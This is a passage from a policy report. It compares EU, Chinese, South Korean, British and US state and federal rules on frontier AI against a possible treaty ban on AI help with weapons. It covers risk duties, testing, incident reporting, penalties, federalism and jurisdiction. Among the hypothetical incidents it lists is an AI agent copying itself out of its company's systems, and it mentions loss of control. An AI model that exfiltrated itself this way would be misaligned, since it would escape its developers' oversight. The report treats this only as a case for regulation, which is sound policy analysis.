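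Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The weapons risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" at any stage from design to use, which is close to a legal definition of uplift. This wording has no minimum number of victims and no exclusion for public information, so it would cover a model that assembles scattered facts into a workable plan, a case that SB 53 leaves unsettled.

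The Code's definition of cyber risk covers help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including automated discovery of software flaws. Unlike SB 53, it includes attacks that a person launches with the model's help. The Code also encourages companies to reduce biological risks without unduly weakening models that are useful for medicine.

Signatories promise to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and then assess it again. This is the closest any official text in this comparison comes to banning the release of a model that would help with weapons.

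But the company decides what is acceptable. It has to divide each risk into levels based on what the model can do, explain which safeguards each level requires, and leave a safety margin in case the tests understated the danger. Company B, whose framework allowed it to release a nerve agent coach with a content filter, could try the same policy in Europe. The policy would be harder to defend there, because the AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework and the Code requires methods that are at least state of the art. Officials could object that a filter alone is not enough.

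The testing rules are also stricter than in the American states. Evaluations must be state of the art and include open-ended testing. The Code mentions studies of human uplift as an optional method. Signatories must send the AI Office all results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. After release, signatories must generally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible, since refusals can hide a model's capabilities.

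A treaty partner would notice two weaknesses in the reports. The company must send its full report by the day of release, but it can ask for up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version and the office believes it is acting in good faith. The public could therefore have a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the test results. Companies may also redact what their home country's national security laws require them to. For an American company, this could include tests of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons.

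The Code is much better than SB 53 at revealing incidents. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A breach includes the theft of model weights and a model copying itself out of the company's systems, even if nobody is hurt. The Code would require an incident report on four of the five invented events used to test California's definition: the theft by a foreign intelligence service, the agent that copied itself, the two ricin deaths, and the murder with a retrained stolen model.

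If police arrest a man before he can release his pathogen, the case is a near miss under the Code. The company may then have to reassess its framework or update its report on the model, but the incident deadlines do not apply.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has since sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

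Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It may do so to judge compliance when a provider's answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the AI Act's scientific panel. The Commission can ask for access to the model through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. According to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, draft procedural rules would extend this access to model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them.

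The power to test models is the EU's biggest advantage over the American state laws, which leave regulators to rely on what companies and their auditors write. A European official who doubts a company's claim that its model refuses to help with toxins can have the model tested.

Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores a request can be fined. The clause on bringing a company into line with its legal duties refers to Articles 53 and 54, which contain the paperwork and representation duties, but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can still demand safeguards if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, but a company's lawyers would point to the omission.

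The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

The Commission can fine a company for negligence as well as for intentional breaches. In the case of the Ohio poisoner, the American weapons offences did not cover the company's failure to test long conversations. If the man had lived in Lyon, the Commission could have fined the company for inadequate testing without waiting for anyone to die. The company could defend itself at a hearing and appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. An appeal would give treaty partners a public judgment to read.

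The EU cannot imprison anyone under the AI Act because criminal law remains with the member states. To show that it keeps the ban, Germany would cite the AI Act for companies and its own War Weapons Control Act for individuals. Each of the other 26 countries would cite the AI Act and its own criminal code.

### China's content rules and filing system

China's most relevant binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures forbid AI services from generating content that endangers national security, promotes terrorism or violence, or breaks other laws. The list does not mention weapons, but it would almost certainly cover directions for making sarin.

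China's rules apply to outputs, so a provider breaks them when its model gives a forbidden answer. In this narrow sense, Chinese law is closer than EU law to prohibiting AI help with weapons. However, its list of forbidden content also includes material that harms the country's image or undermines national unity. A foreign government reading the list would learn that China controls what chatbots produce, but very little about how seriously officials take weapons specifically.

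In China, a service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means most public chatbots, must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. The company submits its assessment report, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials review the file and may test the model before they pass it to the national office.

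A technical document from February 2024 sets out what the assessment should cover, and a national standard based on it followed in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups, covering political content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Under a general clause, providers should also pay attention to the danger that people will use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but this is not one of the 31 risks, so the compulsory questions need not include it.

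The pass mark would also be too low for a weapons test. The regulator may tolerate a few bad answers in every hundred on political content, but one complete recipe for a pathogen would be a disaster. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the company's test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. If a sample of 1,000 included 20 questions about nerve agents and germs, the model could give dangerous answers to all 20, fail another 80 questions on other subjects, and still pass. A separate test requires the model to refuse 95% of the questions it should not answer, but that test is built around the same 31 risks.

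The Interim Measures have much stronger rules on reporting users. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must act against the user, for example by suspending the account, and must keep the records and report the user to the authorities. No American law required OpenAI to do this when ChatGPT users asked about ricin. The rule would also apply when police arrest a man growing a pathogen before he can use it, the only one of the five events that the European deadlines do not cover. Western legislators would hesitate to copy the whole duty, which in China also covers political offences, but they could easily draft one limited to weapons.

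The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They do not cover models that a company uses only in its own laboratory or tools that only other businesses can use. Several leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, and filing a service gives the regulator little control over what people then do with them.

Penalties come mostly from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which since January 2026 has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the worst cases. Regulators can also order a service to stop. Individuals can be prosecuted under the Criminal Law, which includes an unusual offence of teaching criminal methods, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The offence requires intent, so it would apply to a chemist who coached a terrorist but probably not to a company whose chatbot gave the same help.

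China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework gives the weapons problem its fullest treatment. A national standards committee published it in September 2024, and Chinese experts revised it a year later under the regulator's guidance. It warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, produce and use nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and it also describes automated hacking. The 2024 version recommends keeping sensitive weapons data out of training material and registering systems whose computing power passes a certain level. The revised version adds that extremists could use a poorly controlled model to learn how to make such weapons.

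The framework suggests that Chinese and Western officials have much the same worries, which would help negotiators. But it does almost nothing to implement a ban on AI help with weapons, because a company could ignore all of it without breaking any rule. Chinese regulators could change this without a new statute by adding weapons to the risks that companies must test for before filing.

### South Korea's safety duty and its grace period

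South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). Article 32 sets safety duties for high-performance AI, separately from the rules on "high-impact" uses, such as AI in hospitals (Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*). A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, run a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

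The government set the computing threshold by decree at 10^26 operations, the same as in California. Under the decree, the duty applies only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. No Korean developer appears to have passed the computing threshold by the time the Act took effect, so the duty applied mainly to foreign companies, if it applied to any.

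Article 32 does not mention weapons or prescribe any particular test. A company that assessed its model only for racial bias would struggle to argue that it had identified the risks, but the Act gives the ministry no list of weapons questions to check the assessment against. South Korea has a separate act on chemical and biological weapons that covers individuals who make them.

The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, about $20,000. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds refusing an inspection. Neither list includes a breach of Article 32 itself. If a company never tested its model for weapons help,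 the ministry would have to discover this and order a correction, and could fine the company only if it disobeyed.

According to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would generally defer fines and fact-finding investigations except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life. A government could hardly cite this exception to show that it keeps a preventive ban, because officials can normally investigate under it only after the harm has occurred.

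IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the grace period on penalties a deliberate attempt to neutralise the law and quotes official documents that describe its effect as identical to a regulatory moratorium. The criticism is a little too harsh, since the ministry rejected calls to suspend the obligations themselves, according to Yoo (2025), *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. Companies have had a legal duty to comply since January 2026, and those with careful lawyers will have started to do so. But a treaty partner should give little weight to the penalties until the ministry ends the grace period.

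### The United Kingdom's institute and its older laws

The Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, but Britain still has no such law. The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology and hacking, among other things. The institute says it tested more than 30 models in its first two years. It tests them by agreement with the companies, and it cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine a company that ignores its findings.

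In the testing row of the draft AI matrix, Britain would leave the legal column blank but have a good deal to write in the record column. That record is evidence that competent people are doing the testing, but the testing depends on companies' goodwill. A company that expected a bad result could stop cooperating, and treaty partners might never hear about it.

Britain's older laws also cover nuclear weapons. Section 47 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it a crime to do anything that "facilitates" another person's making of a nuclear weapon, knowing or having reason to believe that it will have that effect. The maximum sentence is life in prison. Because "reason to believe" is enough, the offence might apply to a company that ignored clear warnings about a customer. The Act also lets a minister authorise conduct that would otherwise be criminal, which protects Britain's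 own nuclear weapons programme.

Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used for hacking or another computer offence. Read literally, this could cover almost any capable AI model with millions of customers, since some customers are bound to misuse it. Security testers raised the same worry about their own tools when Parliament added the section in 2006. Prosecutors have applied it much more narrowly, to people who supply tools mainly for criminals, so a treaty partner would be unwise to treat it as a rule on AI models.

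### Five questions

The table covers only rules that apply to AI companies and leaves out each country's criminal laws on weapons. The marks follow the 1540 matrices, except that a dash means there is no binding provision.

| | European Union | China | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is weapons help prohibited? | ? Signatories promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk | ? General ban on illegal content | – | – |
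| Is testing required? | X State-of-the-art evaluation | ? Compulsory, but mainly for political and social content | ? Risk assessment above 10^26 operations | – Tests by agreement |
| Can the state check? | X Commission can test the model | X Regulator reviews public services before launch | ? Ministry can investigate, but mostly deferred this | – |
| Must companies report? | X Serious incidents | X Illegal content and users | ? Results of safety measures | – |
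| Is there a penalty? | X Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | X Suspension, and fines under other laws | ? Up to 30 million won for disobeying an order | – |

By number of Xs, the EU ranks first with four and China second with three. South Korea and Britain have none, and South Korea ranks ahead of Britain only because of its question marks. For weapons help, the order of the last three is doubtful. China's X for checking refers to a review that need not include any weapons questions, while Britain has no X even though its institute regularly tests for chemical and biological dangers. Britain would probably rank well above China on how likely it is that a competent official tried to get a nerve agent recipe out of a particular model before its launch.

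Regulators also step in at different times. China's filing works like a licence, because a company needs approval before it opens a chatbot to the public. The EU lets a company launch at its own risk, and can then fine it and order it to withdraw the model. Britain mostly acts after a crime has been committed. An approval system creates a file on every service, including harmless ones, whereas a liability system creates records only when something has gone wrong or an official is suspicious. If two countries had issued no fines, the one with ten thousand approved filings would seem to supervise AI vigorously and the one with no files would seem to neglect it, even if their models were equally safe.

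Courts and publicity also affect how much foreign governments can learn about enforcement. The EU has to give a company its preliminary findings before fining it, and the company can appeal in court. The Chinese regulator publishes the names of services that complete the filing but does not normally publish its reasons for rejecting others, so it might be blocking dangerous models quite often without foreign governments knowing.

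The four governments could respond in different ways if a company found, a week before launch, that its new model could coach a beginner through making a nerve agent. In the EU, a company that signed the Code has promised to fix the model or hold it back, and the Commission could demand the model's withdrawal if the company broke that promise. In China, the regulator could refuse the filing if someone had tested the model for this ability. The Korean ministry could order the company to reduce the risk if the model was large enough, but during the grace period it would probably not have investigated. In Britain, the institute might well have found the problem first, and a minister could ask the company to wait.

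## State and provincial laws as evidence for a whole country

The United States also has frontier AI laws, but they were passed by California, New York and Illinois, where only about a fifth of Americans live. If the country joined a ban on AI help with weapons, the federal government would make the promise, and its treaty partners would have to decide how far to rely on state laws that it did not write and currently opposes.

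### A treaty binds the whole country

Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, makes a treaty binding on each party "in respect of its entire territory" unless the parties intended otherwise. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its internal law to justify breaking a treaty. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law. If a treaty required members to prohibit the release of dangerous models, and a company in Nevada lawfully released one, the United States could not excuse the breach by citing a California law that banned such releases.

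The case of José Medellín, a Mexican whom Texas sentenced to death, shows that a single state can put the whole country in breach of international law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American authorities had violated the rights of Medellín and other Mexican prisoners to contact their consulates, and that American courts had to review their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that neither the international judgment nor the president's instruction bound Texas, which executed Medellín that August. The International Court then found that the United States had broken its order to prevent the execution, although the federal government had wanted to comply.

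Negotiators can soften the rule with a federal clause, which reduces what a federal country promises on matters that its states or provinces control. Under the American Convention on Human Rights, for example, the national government only has to take suitable steps so that its states can adopt the necessary laws. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime lets a federal country limit its duties to fit its division of powers, and the United States used this option when it ratified in 2006. However, the clause does not let a country exclude or substantially reduce its duty to pass the required criminal laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no federal clause and allows no reservations to its main articles.

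A federal clause would make an AI treaty easier for Washington to sign, but partners would have less assurance about companies in states without good laws. If negotiators include one, they should at least require each federal country to report which of its states have a law and which developers each law covers.

Federal constitutions also differ on whether the central government can legislate where states or provinces have not. In 1937 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, held that signing labour treaties did not let the Canadian parliament legislate on matters that belonged to the provinces. Australia's High Court took the opposite view in 1983, when it let the national parliament stop Tasmania from building a dam on a World Heritage site. The Canadian parliament could more easily create an AI weapons offence than implement a labour treaty, because criminal law in Canada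 is federal.

### Missouri v. Holland and Bond v. United States

American law is closer to Australia's. Two federal courts had struck down a 1913 law protecting migratory birds because they thought only the states could regulate hunting. The United States then made a bird treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden, Ray Holland, from enforcing this law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court sided with the warden, reasoning that Congress can pass the laws needed to carry out a valid treaty.

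Congress could therefore almost certainly pass a national ban on AI help with weapons. Its power over interstate commerce would cover companies that sell AI services across the country. *Missouri v. Holland* would help Congress reach conduct outside commerce, such as someone running a downloaded model at home and advising a friend.

*Bond v. United States* makes this second kind of case harder. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Over several months she spread two irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, letterbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend got a minor burn on her thumb. Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Bond only over harassing calls and letters, and declined to charge her with assault. Federal prosecutors then charged her under section 229, the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention,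 and she received a six-year prison sentence.

Read literally, section 229 covered what Bond did, because it forbids using toxic chemicals except for peaceful and other permitted purposes. All nine justices nevertheless voted in 2014 to reverse the conviction. Six held that Congress must be clear if it wants a chemical weapons law to cover purely local crimes, which states normally prosecute, and that section 229 was not clear enough. They indicated that assassination, terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering would be different. The other three thought that the statute covered Bond's conduct, but that Congress had no power to go so far.

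Since *Bond*, the United States has depended partly on state law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. If someone burns a neighbour with chemicals, the federal law, section 229, may not apply, leaving only the state's assault law. The majority found this acceptable, noting that Article VII lets each member implement the convention in accordance with its own constitutional processes. But Pennsylvania had an assault law and chose not to use it against Bond. A foreign lawyer who read only the text of section 229 would also have missed the gap in federal law.

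Drafters of a federal AI offence should therefore state expressly that it covers an attack on one person, because a court could otherwise limit it to mass attacks. Section 229 probably would not cover a man who used a chatbot to repeat Bond's crime, but it would probably still cover the Ohio man who kills two colleagues with ricin, which is much closer than Bond's irritants to what people ordinarily call a chemical weapon.

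### What Washington has done so far

No US federal statute regulates frontier AI. The closest federal commitment is a voluntary accord on superintelligence that President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court could enforce it, so it would add little to a country's evidence beyond the names of the companies that signed.

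The administration has put more effort into opposing state laws. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted, or overridden, wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

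The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. The group is right about the executive order, which only directs federal officials. State laws give way to the Constitution, to federal statutes and treaties, and to regulations that Congress has authorised. A policy statement from the commission is much weaker than any of these, although the commission could cite it in court.

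Federal pressure can still change state laws before any court rules. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026 with a version based on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it next session.

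### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could settle this dispute with a national law. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The July House text sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, and companies in higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

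| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report risks from internal use; register with the government |
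| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier |

As in Illinois, the annual auditor would check only whether a company had followed its own framework, however weak. To close this gap, the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office treats these requirements as binding on companies, but the section that obliges companies to write a framework does not mention the requirements and should have a cross-reference to them.

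For very large developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier would have to be independent of the AI industry and would see unredacted records. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe its planned fixes, and the verifier would then have a week to give its opinion of them. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the company ignored its advice. People injured by the model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct.

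However, the July text does not expressly require the company to make the fixes. The company could face penalties for refusing access or failing to answer the verifier, but not just for releasing a model that the verifier considered inadequately protected. The government could write rules on when fixes become compulsory. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, complains that the bill lets developers decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. This is the bill's main defect for a ban on AI help with weapons, though treaty partners would learn far more from a verifier's reports than from a company's own framework.

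Most breaches carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that withheld records for 30 days could owe $30 million, whereas California's cap is $1 million per violation with no daily multiplier. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue, but they would have to wait if the federal attorney general took up the same violations. Their power to sue would be useful evidence for a partner country that suspected Washington of protecting its leading companies, because a state attorney general from another political party could bring the case.

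The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does, covering the theft of model weights and loss of control over a model even if nobody gets hurt. Of the five invented events used to test California's definition, the bill would require a company to report the theft by a foreign intelligence service, the agent that copied itself and the stolen model that led to a murder. The company would probably not have to report the two ricin deaths or the arrest of a man growing a pathogen. Members of the public could also report events, so a police officer or a worried employee might report some that companies don't have to.

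### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even while only the company's staff used it. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary judgment, but would normally give the company a chance to fix the problem first. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs.

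The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with any necessary redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. The orders would be the best evidence of enforcement that any American AI law has yet provided for. A foreign government could see from them which model the United States had stopped and why, which it could not easily have learned from the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic.

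The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably prevent the government from sending another letter like the Anthropic one on those grounds. Companies would gain a fair procedure, but a government bound by a treaty would lose a quick way to act in cases below the bill's threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion, unless it could give a different reason.

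### Ceiling or floor

Section 9(b) of the July text bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the section targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. The word "new" might exempt them, since California could argue that a duty in force since January 2026 is not new. The sponsors evidently did not intend that reading.

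The bill would preserve some useful state rules, including general laws, criminal laws on the use of AI, and rules that protect children. Read literally, it would also let a state ban the release of dangerous models, as New York's legislature originally wanted to do, because such a ban does not concern disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers would reply that another clause protects state rules on AI use only if those rules impose no substantive obligations on developers about releasing models.

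Timing is a more immediate problem. If the July text had become law on 1 January 2027, California could have lost the power to enforce its framework duty that day, because Section 9(b) has no delay. Companies would have had up to a year to meet the federal duty. The largest companies would also have had up to a year to hire a verifier, counted from the day the government licensed the first one with room for clients. ARI raises the same objection and adds that the ban on state laws has no end date. Passing a stronger federal law might therefore have temporarily weakened the evidence that the United States could show.

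The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework on frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced so many state laws.

Trahan's summary of 19 November replaces Section 9(b) with floor preemption, meaning a federal minimum that lets stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast reports that weaker state laws would give way. Officials or courts would still have to decide which laws are stricter, and the answer can differ by company. A developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $400 million in AI spending over three years counts as large in California but not under the July bill. One with $60 million in revenue over three years and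 $2 billion in spending would be large under the bill but not in California. The simplest solution would be to compare the laws duty by duty and make each company meet the stricter version of each duty.

Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, wants a single national approach and argues that inconsistent rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a weak objection to state frontier laws, since few small businesses train models above 10^26 operations. A federal minimum that states can add to would also serve treaty partners better than a federal limit on what states can require. Treaty partners could rely on one federal law for the whole country, and a state that repealed its own law would remove only what it had added.

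### Prospects in the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027. Obernolte hopes to pass the House's summer AI legislation before then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). He may have meant a wider package, because the newspaper describes $100 million a year for a federal AI standards centre, which is not in the FRONTIER Act.

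*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

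In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill before the election. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court (Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). That power would bring American law closer to a ban on AI help with weapons than the FRONTIER Act does. The draft would also override state laws. Its text was still unpublished in mid-September.

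Other members want more, including Representative Ro Khanna. He plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. If Trump vetoed a bill that protected state laws, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, which means at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. Treaty partners therefore shouldn't assume that a federal law is coming soon.

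### The European comparison

In the United States, state legislatures wrote the rules on AI developers, while weapons crimes and the armed forces are mostly federal matters. The European Union has the reverse arrangement, in which central institutions regulate AI models under the AI Act and member states run criminal law and their armed forces.

This arrangement makes the EU's rules on companies more durable evidence than American state laws. No single member can repeal the AI Act, and EU law overrides conflicting national law. If a member state fails to meet its duties, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. The American federal government cannot do the same to California, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1990s that Congress may not order states to pass laws or make their officials enforce federal ones.

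Partners might still struggle to find out which European authority is responsible for what. The EU's members belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the EU itself does not. Both would probably need to join an AI ban. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the EU and its members have all joined, has a good rule for this. Any other party may ask who is responsible for a matter, and if the EU and its members don't answer within a reasonable time or contradict each other, they become jointly liable. An AI treaty could let parties ask federal countries the same question. The US government would already be responsible under the treaty, but it would have to disclose which duties it was leaving to the states.

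### Whether the American state laws count

The best argument for counting state laws is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. A law there binds the companies whose conduct matters most, and international law treats the acts of a country's regional authorities as acts of the country. If the treaty required due diligence, it would be a mistake for a partner to ignore duties that leading developers have to meet. But Microsoft and Amazon are based in Washington State, companies can move, and someone with a downloaded model can live anywhere. State laws could help show due diligence, but they would not fulfill a promise to legislate for the whole country.

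A stricter view is that the laws should count only if the federal government vouches for them. This view has some merit, because partners would have a treaty with the federal government, which would currently be citing laws that its own task force exists to challenge. But California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 even if the president opposes it. Federal endorsement would also guarantee less than it appears to, since Bush fully supported compliance in Medellín's case and still could not make Texas comply. A useful endorsement would therefore include a promise to notify partners when a state law changes, and a federal statute that would take over if a state law were no longer in force.

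A state law in force has some value as evidence, even though the state legislature can repeal it and Congress can override it. National laws can also be repealed or expire, as the federal programme for securing chemical plants did in 2023. State laws are more fragile, though, because either legislature or the courts can undo them. In 2003, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments. This fragility is a reason to check state laws often.

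Each of the three state laws would get an X on the draft AI matrix for its incident reporting rules. An examiner grading the whole country should instead give a question mark and list the states, the developers covered and the date of the last check.

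## Reach over foreign developers and cloud services

An AI company can have its offices in one country, run its model on servers in another and serve users in a third. A government that cites its laws as proof that it complies with a ban on AI help with weapons therefore has to explain which of these companies, servers and users the laws cover, and how it would enforce them against a company abroad.

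### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law lets a state apply its laws to people and events that have a sufficient connection with it. Four kinds of connection matter for an AI ban:

- Territory: a state may regulate what happens on its soil, including what a rented server does there.
- Effects: a state may regulate conduct abroad that does substantial harm at home. In 1945 a US appeals court used this reasoning to apply American competition law to a cartel of foreign aluminium producers. South Korea's AI Basic Act also covers acts abroad that affect Korean users or the Korean market.
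- Nationality: a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are.
- Protection of the state: a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its security or basic functions, such as forging its currency.

If a foreign company's chatbot helped someone plan a nerve agent attack in Paris, France could claim jurisdiction based on effects in its territory, and probably also on protection of the state. But this would only let France make rules for the company, and it could not send police to the company's offices abroad.

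In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice separated a state's power to apply its law to conduct outside its territory from its power to enforce that law there. The French steamer Lotus had hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch when the Lotus reached Constantinople. The Court found that Turkey had broken no rule by applying its criminal law to him. It also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission.

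In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese AI company DeepSeek about its chatbot. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority disagreed and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but the authority could not inspect DeepSeek's offices in China. A state that cannot enforce its law abroad has to use what it controls at home, such as app stores, payments, the company's local assets or access to its market.

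### European and Californian rules for companies elsewhere

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers of AI systems when people in the EU use the systems' output.

Article 54 of the EU AI Act is meant to prevent the reply that DeepSeek gave Italy. A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before offering a model there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of openly published models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

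The representative gives European officials an address and a set of documents, but the fines for breaking the model rules fall on the provider. A company with no assets in Europe could ignore a fine if it were willing to lose its European customers. The threat of losing those customers should work well on large commercial developers, but it is much weaker against a group that publishes a model for free and doesn't care who downloads it.

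The EU's rules also depend on where a model is sold, not where its developer is based. A French developer that sold its model only outside the EU would probably not have to follow them. China's Interim Measures have the same limit. Under the measures, the internet regulator must have other bodies take technical action against foreign services that break Chinese rules, which in practice can mean blocking them.

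California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses, regardless of where the company is. A developer in Texas or Paris could fall under it, but American courts presume that a state's law does not govern conduct wholly outside the state. California would therefore have to point to the company's business in California. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. The ruling helps California, but the pork law regulated goods sold in the state, while SB 53 regulates a company's policies and reports. Collecting a penalty from a developer abroad would be harder still, because courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penal laws.

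### Extending the nationality rule to companies

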